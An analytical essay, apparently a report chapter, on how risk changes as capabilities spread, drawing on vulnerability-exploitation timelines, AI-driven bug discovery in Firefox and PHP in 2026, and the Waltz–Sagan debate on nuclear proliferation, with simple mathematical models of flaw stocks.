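Attackers now often exploit software flaws much sooner. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw. That time fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025, so attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. In the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset used by Mayoral-Vilches, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days to zero over the same years.

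Security companies give less dramatic figures. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long serious flaws take to reach the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports VulnCheck's figures on the time until the first known exploitation.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
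|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to exploitation, mean | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) | Google, in Help Net Security |
| Disclosure to exploitation, median | 771 days (2018) | 0 days (2025) | Mayoral-Vilches |
| Publication to US government list, median | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) | Rapid7 |
| Publication to known exploitation, median | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | VulnCheck, in Infosecurity Magazine |

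The figures differ partly because they cover different flaws. The Zero Day Clock appears to group flaws by year of disclosure. When Mayoral-Vilches took his data in July 2026, attackers had had at most eighteen months to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2025. A median of 771 days was therefore impossible for that year, so some of the apparent collapse must come from this cut-off. VulnCheck avoids the problem by counting flaws of any age with newly discovered evidence of exploitation. Its median is much longer but has also fallen.

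The share of flaws that attackers exploit on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). In the same half-year, about 30% of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Attackers exploit some flaws quickly, but old ones stay dangerous for a long time, as phf did.

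All these figures describe only flaws that attackers did exploit. In the data that Mayoral-Vilches uses, that is less than 1% of published flaws.

Defenders have become slower at patching. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on the US government's list in 2025. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days the year before to 43, and the share of flaws fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Organisations also had more such flaws to fix. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), a researcher at Qualys, the security company that supplied over a billion records for the study, describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind.

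Slow patching may now matter more than attacks that begin before a patch is released. If the share of unpatched systems falls exponentially with a median of 43 days, A is about 62 days. This means that when the means of attack spread immediately, each flaw causes as much exposure as 62 days without any defence. Attacks that begin a week before the patch add at most seven days, whereas returning to the previous year's median of 32 days would remove about 16. The calculation assumes that everybody patches eventually, which favours defenders.

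AI does not explain most of these trends. Mayoral-Vilches notes that most of the fall in his figures came before AI agents could do such work. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the cases that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025. He blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures, not on AI.

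So far, AI may have helped defenders more than attackers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told the magazine that the most advanced models seemed more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But these data end in June 2026, before the release of GLM-5.3, the open model that came close to Mythos Preview on one hacking test. They therefore could not yet show any period of higher risk that widely available AI might bring.

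### Technology that is useful before it is reliable

Risk can also peak because of the technology itself, even if defenders do nothing. People may start to rely on a system that works fairly well but still makes serious mistakes. Geist and Lohn described this danger in a 2018 paper for the research organisation RAND on AI and nuclear war, based on workshops with experts. The participants agreed that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking an enemy's missiles.

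Russia and China keep many of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, which are hard to find and so could survive a first strike. Destroying a launcher is difficult even for an attacker who has just seen it, because it can move while the warhead is in flight. RAND researchers calculated that the United States would need three 475-kiloton warheads to destroy a single launcher if the warheads took ten minutes to arrive.

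An AI system that tracks a rival's missiles would worry no one if it hardly worked, but it could be dangerous if it worked fairly well. Its owner might trust it too much and attempt a disarming strike, or the rival might overestimate it and fire first for fear of losing its missiles. Geist and Lohn expect the risk to fall as the system becomes more reliable or people learn its limits. They think that in the long run AI could make nuclear war less likely if it makes fewer errors than people do.

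A simple formula gives the same rise and fall. If a system is right a fraction r of the time, and people rely on it for the same fraction of decisions, then r(1 − r) of all decisions rest on a wrong answer. That is 9% when r is 0.1, 25% when r is 0.5 and 9% again when r is 0.9. If progress stalled with r near 0.5, the risk would stay near its peak.

The evidence here is expert opinion, since no country has fought a nuclear war with or without AI. But the argument applies to any capability that takes practice to handle safely. Each new holder may go through its own period of using untested, unreliable equipment, so the spread of the capability can keep the danger high long after the first holder's systems have become reliable.

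## What nuclear proliferation shows about new holders

Most of the calculations so far give every holder the same fixed yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are a good test of that assumption, because their holders are few and well known, and we can study eighty years of their behaviour. The United States was the only holder until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Nine states now have nuclear weapons.

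If the yearly risk per state had stayed constant, nine states would pose 4.5 times the risk of two. But a war needs two sides, so the risk might instead follow the number of pairs of states that could fight each other. Each of n states can fight n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice:

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

In 1949 there were two nuclear-armed states, which made one pair. Today's nine make 36 pairs, and a tenth state would add nine more. If every pair were equally dangerous, the risk would now be 36 times what it was in 1949.

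Some pairs of nuclear states are far more dangerous than others. Britain and France are allies, while India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly over Kashmir. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) scored the level of military conflict between pairs of states for each year from 1954 to 2010, and the highest score in the data was 7. They counted 44 nuclear pairs, presumably leaving out South Africa and North Korea because South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons before North Korea got any.

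| Pair | Years in which both had nuclear weapons | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States and China | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States and Soviet Union or Russia | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States and Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union or Russia and China | 47 | 0.80 |
| All 44 nuclear pairs | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Twenty-five of the 44 pairs had no conflict. When the scores are summed over the years, the five pairs in the table account for roughly 85% of all conflict between nuclear states, and India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter. If New Zealand acquired nuclear weapons, it would add as many pairs as any other new nuclear state, but probably very little danger of war.

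### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear-armed states might even make war rarer. He reasoned from the harm that states expect war to do them. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected an easy victory, and states that go to war with conventional weapons know that even defeat will do them limited harm. But a state that attacks a nuclear power may lose its cities, and its leaders can see this without a precise estimate of the enemy's strength.

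This is deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening punishment. Waltz distinguishes it from defence, which makes the attack difficult to carry out. In the hazard formula, deterrence lowers the rate of attempts but not their chance of success.

Deterrence works only on rulers who care about the punishment. Waltz thought that even brutal rulers do, because they want to have a country left to rule. Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. More than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and Waltz could not imagine an Egyptian government risking the loss of those cities to destroy Israel.

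Deterrence also requires that some weapons survive a surprise attack. Waltz believed that a few hidden bombs were enough, because an attacker would have to be sure of destroying all of them. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of ten bombs, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives.

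Critics feared that new nuclear states would lose control of their weapons. Waltz answered that any country able to build a bomb has expert staff and every incentive to look after it. He noted that the existing powers had kept control of their weapons even when the weapons were crude and relations between the powers were at their worst. He also expected few preventive attacks on new programmes, because a country hit early can rebuild and one hit late may already have a bomb to retaliate with. Israel had just bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981, and he thought this had made Arab states more determined to get the bomb.

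Waltz defended slow proliferation. He considered it fortunate that only seven states had acquired nuclear weapons in 35 years, because rapid changes can be unsettling. He also accepted that a small nuclear state might one day use its weapons, though he did not expect the superpowers to join in. He was later more confident, and *Waltzing to Armageddon*, a review in The National Interest, quotes his claim that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero".

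### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who debated Waltz in a joint book in 1995, agreed that a rational government would have good reason to avoid nuclear war. But governments rely on large military organisations to handle nuclear weapons. These organisations have their own habits and interests, and Sagan thought those habits and interests could make each of Waltz's assumptions false.

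Sagan argued that officers are more likely than civilians to see war with a rival as inevitable, and so to favour striking before the rival is ready. This matters most where soldiers run the government, as they often have in Pakistan. Waltz thought that soldiers might be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty. Waltz's own paper has evidence for both views. President Truman's navy secretary made a speech that seemed to favour preventive war, and both superpowers considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but neither attacked it.

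Sagan also doubted that armed forces would reliably hide and protect their bombs. In the early 1950s, American planners intended to send bombers to overseas bases that a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed. Outside researchers had to persuade them of the danger. A new nuclear state may have no such critics, or may not listen to them.

Accidents are an even harder objection for Waltz to answer, because threats cannot deter an act that nobody intends. In one of Sagan's cases, on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

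*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) includes the bear in a list of 60 historical incidents, one of which is the use of nuclear weapons in 1945. It describes 14 ways a nuclear war could start, several involving false alarms, but does not estimate the probability of any, partly because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. By some accounts, a Soviet submarine commander in the same crisis ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch; by others, the submarine was never close to firing.

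Some new nuclear states may add more accident risk than others. The danger from a false alarm probably depends less on the number of states than on how many weapons they have and how fast they can launch them. Baum and colleagues explain that keeping forces on high alert is thought to strengthen deterrence but makes an accidental launch more likely. A state that stores ten disassembled bombs could be safer in this respect than the United States was in 1962. But a state whose rival's missiles could arrive within minutes has very little time to check an alarm.

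The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not settle the argument. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union's first test, there would still have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. With so little evidence, estimates depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. *What Are the Odds* (2018) uses Bayesian statistics to combine such assumptions with the limited data, and estimates that the total probability of nuclear war from three pathways is quite high. This conclusion held up under the paper's own uncertainty checks, but a reader who shares Waltz's starting assumptions need not accept it.

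### What a formal model can settle

Waltz and Sagan describe opposing effects. In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, Intriligator and Brito (1981) used a formal model to study how these effects combine. A new nuclear state might start a war, but it may also make other nuclear states more hesitant to start one, because they cannot be sure how it would react.

A simplified version, in which all the states are alike, shows what the answer depends on. Let p(n) be the yearly chance that any one of n nuclear states starts a nuclear war. If these chances are small, the total is about n × p(n). One more state lowers the total only if

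(n + 1) × p(n + 1) < n × p(n)

so each state's chance must fall by more than 1/(n + 1). When a third state gets the bomb, that means a fall of more than a third. When a tenth gets it, a fall of more than a tenth is enough.

If each new nuclear state makes every state 20% less likely to start a war, the total risk rises until there are four nuclear states, stays the same when a fifth is added, and falls after that. With nine states, it is slightly lower than with two. If each new state reduces the chance by only 5%, the total risk keeps rising until there are nineteen.

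A tenth nuclear state would raise the total risk of war if it made the other nine 9% less likely to start one, but lower the total if it made them 11% less likely. Nobody can predict the change that precisely. Brito and Intriligator (1996) came to the same conclusion in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, fifteen years after their first paper. To predict even whether the risk will rise or fall, a model has to predict how much each state's behaviour will change, which they considered beyond most models in economics and political science. They thought accidents and other inadvertent acts probably mattered more than deliberate war.

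Accidents make it harder for a new nuclear state to reduce the total risk of war. Suppose nine states each have a 0.1% yearly chance of starting a war deliberately and another 0.1% chance of starting one by accident, for a total of 1.8%. A tenth state with the same chance of an accident joins, and each of the ten is now 15% less likely to attack deliberately than each of the nine was before. The risk of deliberate war falls from 0.9% to 0.85%, but the risk of accidental war rises from 0.9% to 1%, so the total rises to 1.85%. Each state's chance of attacking deliberately would have to fall by 20% to keep the total at 1.8%.

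Berkowitz (1985), in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, concluded that both sides of the debate are probably right some of the time, depending on how well nuclear powers can deter each other. If so, no general rule about the number of nuclear states is enough, and each new case needs its own assessment.

### How new nuclear states have behaved

Nuclear wars are too rare to analyse statistically, so researchers study smaller conflicts. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, examined militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. He tested whether the length of time a state has had nuclear weapons affects how often the challenged side reciprocates with military action of its own. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges and to have their own challenges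 reciprocated. The effect reversed as they gained experience.

This finding is direct evidence against a constant risk per holder, and it suggests that a state and its opponents need time to learn what nuclear weapons can and cannot achieve. But a reciprocated dispute may involve only troop movements on both sides. The decline may also have another cause, because countries often seek the bomb when a rivalry is at its worst, and many rivalries would eventually cool without any learning. Only about ten countries have ever had nuclear weapons, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The Cuban missile crisis came thirteen years after the first Soviet test, so if the Soviet Union was learning, it learned slowly.

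The years before a state gets nuclear weapons may be dangerous too. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. Having the weapons made little difference to how often crises occurred, although opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence. Acquiring nuclear weapons therefore seems to carry some step risk, as well as the state risk that follows.

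The best-known statistic in favour of deterrence was wrong. Robert Rauchhaus's 2009 study implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated the analysis with methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference. Bell and Miller (2013) had already explained that a computational error inflated the original effect several million times. Nuclear states also have reasons besides deterrence not to fight each other, such as the distance between many of them and the ruinous effects of even a conventional war between great powers.

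The failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, pairs of nuclear states supply only 0.2% of the yearly observations, so one war more or less between such pairs could change the result. India and Pakistan fought one in 1999, in the Kargil district of Kashmir, with over 1,000 deaths. Waltz's supporters can point out that India fought with restraint. Some scholars attribute that restraint to Pakistan's bomb, while others cite an Indian general who said his government was mainly worried about world opinion.

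Bell and Miller also found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict than other pairs, but not more wars. The extra disputes tended to be with countries that the nuclear state had not fought before, which suggests that it had acquired wider interests rather than the courage to attack stronger enemies. On this view, an Iranian bomb would be more likely to bring new disputes with neighbours in the Gulf than more conflict with Israel.

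That result may not hold either. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, showed that it depends heavily on including every pair of states and treating them as comparable. Most pairs, such as Botswana and Costa Rica, were never likely to fight, so they are poor evidence of what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. Using other methods to account for these differences, Suh found only fragile evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive, but robust evidence that other states target nuclear-armed states less often.

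Bailo and Goldsmith studied three pairs of hostile countries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and the United States and North Korea. For each pair, they combined data from several other pairs to estimate how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons. Only one of the three fitted the theory that nuclear weapons increase conventional fighting between rivals.

All these studies may have missed some of the fighting. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict, in which states oppose each other without their forces fighting directly, for example by arming opposite sides in a civil war. They found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Deterrence may therefore move some violence elsewhere instead of preventing it. But nuclear rivals also tend to be powerful countries with global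 interests, and they might sponsor more wars abroad even without the bomb.

### Which lessons apply to other capabilities

The evidence gives little support to the idea that every nuclear state poses the same risk, but some of the reasons the risk varies apply only to states. Deterrence requires a holder that others can identify and that has something to lose. Waltz dismissed the possibility of an anonymous nuclear attack because no leader could count on staying hidden. Someone who released a contagious virus might well stay hidden, and the threat of punishment would not deter the zealots Esvelt fears.

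For the same reason, a new anonymous holder does not make the others more careful. In the formal model, a tenth nuclear state can lower the total risk because the other nine governments know about it and fear its response. If a tenth person secretly learns to make a pandemic virus, the other nine have no reason to change their plans. The total risk then grows in proportion to the number of holders, as in the independent-actor model, rather than the number of pairs of holders, because a lone attacker needs no opponent.

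Companies are closer to states in how easily they can be deterred. A government can usually find a company and fine it or close it down, so the threat of punishment can lower the rate of reckless acts. States may be harder to deter from using capabilities other than nuclear weapons if their victims cannot quickly prove who attacked them, as often happens with cyberattacks.

How much learning lowers the average holder's risk depends on how fast the capability spreads. If, for illustration, a new holder's yearly risk falls by about 10% with each year of experience and the number of holders grows at a steady rate g, the average holder's risk in the long run is g/(g + 0.1) of a beginner's. With 5% growth a year, that is one third. If the number of holders doubles every year, it is 87%, because most holders are always beginners. North Korea, the newest nuclear state, first tested a bomb in 2006,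 so on the same assumption even its risk would now be about 14% of a beginner's. Waltz's remark that slow spread is fortunate therefore matters even more for capabilities that can spread within months.

Holders also have to survive their mistakes to learn from them. The Soviet and American governments survived the Cuban missile crisis and set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington the next year. An individual who attempts a massacre usually can't try again, and the next attacker may never learn what went wrong.

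Sagan's concern about accidents applies more widely than Waltz's argument about deterrence, because an accident can happen without an enemy or a motive. If anything, the concern is more serious for capabilities that are easy to copy. Waltz was reassured that a country must train people who understand the bomb before it can build one, but someone who downloads an AI model or orders synthetic DNA can skip much of that training.

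## When the number of exploitable flaws is finite

Each time a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers have one fewer to use. If a program has a limited number of flaws, the danger should end when the last one is fixed, however many people have tools for finding them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days also limited the number of flaws, but each side searched for them only once. If both sides keep searching, we can also ask how much harm attackers do before the flaws run out, and how soon.

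### A race for a fixed stock

Suppose a program has K undiscovered flaws. Attackers find each one at a rate α per year and exploit it, while defenders find each one at a rate δ per year and fix it. Only the first discovery of each flaw counts, because attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already fixed, and defenders notice and fix a flaw once attackers use it.

In a short time dt, attackers find a given flaw with chance αdt and defenders with chance δdt. Whenever the discovery comes, the chance that attackers made it is α/(α + δ). After t years, Ke^(−(α + δ)t) flaws are still unfound, so the number that attackers have found first is

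E(t) = K × α/(α + δ) × (1 − e^(−(α + δ)t))

In the long run the last factor approaches 1, and the total is Kα/(α + δ). For 300 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Case | α | δ | Flaws attackers find first | Time to halve the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0.05 | 0.05 | 150 | 6.9 years |
| Much faster defenders | 0.05 | 0.95 | 15 | 8 months |
| Both sides ten times faster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 150 | 8 months |
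| Only attackers ten times faster | 0.5 | 0.05 | 273 | 15 months |

The total depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A tool that makes both sides ten times faster still leaves attackers with 150 flaws, but they get them ten times sooner. At the start they find 150 a year instead of 15, which may be more than the people who respond to attacks can handle. The faster search also does more harm over the first ten years, because at the slower speed attackers would have found only 95 flaws by then.

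Diffusion raises α because more people search for flaws. If twice as many attackers search independently, α doubles. When the rates start out equal, this raises the total from 150 to 200. When defenders are far ahead, with δ at 0.95, the total nearly doubles, from 15 to 29, so even defenders with a large lead have reason to worry about new holders.

A fixed stock of flaws also caps cumulative risk, unlike a constant hazard rate. Suppose each flaw that attackers find first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a terminal catastrophe. The risk over all time is then 14% with 150 such flaws and 1.5% with 15.

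### When new flaws keep arriving

The ceiling disappears if programmers keep adding flaws. Suppose ν new ones arrive each year. The number of unfound flaws eventually settles at ν/(α + δ), where discoveries keep pace with arrivals, and attackers go on finding

να/(α + δ)

flaws first every year. With 20 new flaws a year and equal rates, that is ten a year. With δ at 0.95 and α at 0.05, it is one a year. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to catastrophe, the residual hazard is 1% a year in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

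Once the numbers have leveled off, fifteen years of new flaws do as much harm as the whole original stock of 300, whatever the two rates are. Clearing out old flaws therefore helps a great deal in the first decade or two, but after that the quality of new code matters more.

### Whether flaws are sparse or plentiful

Whether searching for flaws is worthwhile depends on K, the number of exploitable flaws. If a program has 50 flaws, each fix removes 2% of an attacker's choices. If it has 50,000, an attacker who loses one will soon find another, and the published fix may draw attention to a flaw that no attacker would have found.

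According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Eric Rescorla's 2004 work found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software much better, and he questioned whether the benefit outweighed the exposure that follows disclosure.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found some evidence of depletion two years later, in *Milk or Wine*. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Of the reported flaws, 62% were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer over time, as expected if the stock was running down. But the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, which in the model means that α and δ together were at most 0.27 a year. Reports could also have fallen because fewer people were looking at the old code.

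In 2014 the security expert Bruce Schneier asked whether an intelligence agency that finds a flaw should report it or keep it for its own use. Reporting a flaw makes everybody noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but makes little difference if they are plentiful. The same year Dan Geer, another security expert, proposed that the American government buy every flaw on the market, at ten times any other bid, and publish them all. That would work only if the sellers eventually ran out of flaws.

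### How often two people find the same flaw

Nobody can count unfound flaws directly, but the overlap between searches gives an estimate of the total. If two teams search the same program independently and find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. If each team finds 100 flaws and 20 are in common, the estimate is about 500. If only five are in common, it is 2,000.

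Two 2017 estimates of the overlap differ widely. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that their finders had kept private. After a year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of the flaws. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other software and estimated that a second person found 15% to 20% of them within a year. If those rates stayed constant, others would find 44% of a secret stockpile within ten years at the RAND rate, and 80% to 89% at the higher rates.

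The two studies covered different kinds of flaws. People who keep an exploit secret have usually chosen one they expect to last, whereas flaws reported to a browser maker include many easy ones that several people are likely to notice. The RAND figure also leaves out any outsider who found the same flaw and kept it secret.

AI may increase the overlap between the flaws that different searchers find, because many of them now use the same few models. At least three groups found a serious flaw in the programming language PHP in 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, the security firm Calif found it first, and OpenAI and the Google-owned security company Wiz later found it separately with AI tools. Calif had also used OpenAI's models, so the searches were not entirely independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that overlap between similar tools may favour defenders. But it also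 makes the total stock of flaws look smaller than it is.

### What repeated scans of Firefox found

The best recent evidence about the size of a stock of flaws comes from Firefox. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 of the browser's files early in 2026, and that Mozilla confirmed 22 security flaws. Experts had been examining this code for more than two decades, partly by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* compares scanning code with AI to the early days of fuzzing and predicts a substantial backlog of findable flaws in widely used software.

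Firefox, at least, had a large backlog of security flaws. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, meaning that an attacker could trigger them through normal use, such as visiting a web page. Two of the flaws Mozilla described from that spring's work were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security flaws in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*.

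Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reaches a hopeful conclusion: "The defects are finite". Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that human experts could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. The model also hadn't found anything beyond the reach of a top human researcher, so Mozilla didn't expect later models to uncover entirely new forms of flaw. Developers also build a browser in modules that people can understand, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. A footnote adds that as AI does more of the development, code could outgrow human understanding, and flaws could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

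Any program has a finite number of flaws, so what matters is how many are left. Jacobs's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, telling Wired that the tools could cover "as far as we can tell, the full space" of such bugs. But covering every kind of bug doesn't mean finding every bug, and in May Mozilla acknowledged that it had not found them all and that its scans still concentrated on selected files and functions.

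Later searches kept finding more flaws. In July, Mozilla fixed two critical flaws whose attack code was already public, though Mozilla knew of no attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026). On 27 October, Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* credits 102 of them to Mozilla's staff, 41 to OpenAI and 24 to independent researchers. Firefox 160 fixed over 100 more two weeks later, according to Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026).

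Public counts of flaws can mislead. Mozilla used to group many of the flaws its own staff found under one entry, which is why the advisory for Firefox 150 lists only 41 entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each memory-safety flaw. They warn against judging security by such counts, because companies don't have to publish flaws they find themselves.

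April's total of 423 was already a count of individual flaws, however, so it can be roughly compared with later fixes. Firefox 159 and 160 together fixed at least 267 flaws in about four weeks of releases. The rate had therefore fallen by at most 37% since April and was still about ten times that of 2025. If people had searched equally hard throughout, even a 37% fall would mean the stock takes nearly ten months to halve. But OpenAI had joined the search and better models had come out, so the stock may have shrunk faster than the number of fixes did.

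Better models can also increase the number of flaws that somebody can find, which is the number that matters. Mythos Preview found twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had in the same browser a few months earlier. Each improvement in the tools may uncover another layer of flaws, until none remain that any tool could find. Mozilla observed that Mythos Preview found nothing beyond an expert's reach, which suggests that the layers end somewhere. But Mozilla said this after one evaluation, and the fixes since then show that this layer contained more than 271 flaws.

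### Flaws and working attacks

Even so, most of these flaws would not be enough for an attack on their own. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with very limited access to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take control of that process and another to escape from it. If attackers know of 40 flaws of the first kind and two of the second, they have 80 possible combinations, but defenders could remove all of them by fixing the two escape flaws.

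Escapes do seem to be rarer. Only 13 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 were escapes, and Mozilla's staff found 12 of those. None of the 41 flaws OpenAI found was an escape. The two groups may have searched different parts of the browser. If so, a small overlap between their findings would make the total stock of flaws look larger than it is.

Defenders can also remove flaws without finding them. After outside researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in its JavaScript code, Mozilla locked those objects instead of fixing each escape separately. Its records show that the AI models tried this route many times and failed. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes Anthropic's October 2026 announcement that it had checked more than 100 open-source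 libraries this way. Where a proof succeeds, K is zero for the kind of flaw it rules out, but flaws that the requirement does not cover can remain.

### The disclosures of October 2026

Far more software depends on PHP than on Firefox. About 70% of websites reportedly use it, and every version from the last decade had at least one of the two flaws that Calif and the others had found, together called PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to take control of a server. Experts had already noticed some of the underlying weaknesses (in 2024, according to The Vanguard USA, or as early as 2004, according to Sundararajan), but nobody had managed to build a working attack. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had gone unfixed because no human attacker could use it.

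The case complicates the idea that the number of exploitable flaws is fixed. The weakness was already in the code, and people knew about it, but it became exploitable only once researchers had AI to help them. Calif used both AI and human expertise to build its attack, so people may have been able to do it without AI. Still, other old bugs that experts have dismissed as harmless may also prove exploitable.

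PHP2Shell was one of five serious incidents that became public between 16 and 23 October, which security workers began to call "Black October". One was a compromise of cryptographic keys at eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. The other four involved software flaws, and Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows what happened to each.

| Software | Fix released | Known attacks by early November |
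|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | Widespread attempts, including a campaign that took over 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, Google's data-compression software | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws, with few public details |
| Plex Media Server, which stores and streams home video | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| GitLab, a service for storing and developing code | 21 October | None reported |
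| GitLab, an earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including some against the developers of Alpine Linux |

As far as is known, defenders found the PHP flaws before attackers did, but they nearly lost their head start. Somebody leaked details of the attack before the fix was ready, and Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the public announcement. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and millions later. The British government took 32 of its services offline, mostly as a precaution.

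Few of the attempts succeeded. An attack on PHP that works on one server rarely works on the next, because each server has a different memory layout. Hacktron found that leading closed models could adapt an attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested could not. Many open models are only months behind, so that protection may not last long.

Nobody can yet say that discovery is slowing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in published flaws that will take a long time to level off. But security consultant Jake Williams told WIRED that there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

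Both could be right. In the model, faster searching produces more discoveries at first and fewer later. If both sides become ten times faster, a stock of 300 flaws initially yields 300 discoveries a year instead of 30, and the yearly rate stays above that of the slower search for two and a half years. A rise in disclosures during 2026 is therefore what we would expect from either a small stock or a large one. A better test would be to rerun the same tool on unchanged code and count the new flaws it finds.

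### When finding a flaw does not remove it

The model treats a flaw as gone once defenders have found it. In October, the PHP project published no new official release for version 8.1 or older. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the project supplied corrected source code for three old versions and that some distributors made their own updates, but many retired versions got no fix. The firewalls that attackers took over use PHP in their control panels, and their owners may never have known this.

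Suppose a tenth of all computers never receive a fix. With δ at 0.95 and α at 0.05, defenders find 285 of the 300 flaws first, but those flaws stay open on the unfixed computers. If attackers eventually used all 285 there, the harm would equal that of 28.5 fully exposed flaws. Adding the 15 flaws that attackers found first brings the total to 43.5, almost triple the harm in the simple model. The true increase is probably smaller, because attackers never use most published flaws, but it grows as defenders become better at finding flaws than at getting fixes installed.

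Writing the fixes also takes people. More than 100 contributed code to Firefox's clean-up in the spring. Executives at large technology companies told Holley they expected to move thousands of engineers to such work for months. He warned that many volunteers who maintain open-source software have neither access to the best models nor time to act on the results.

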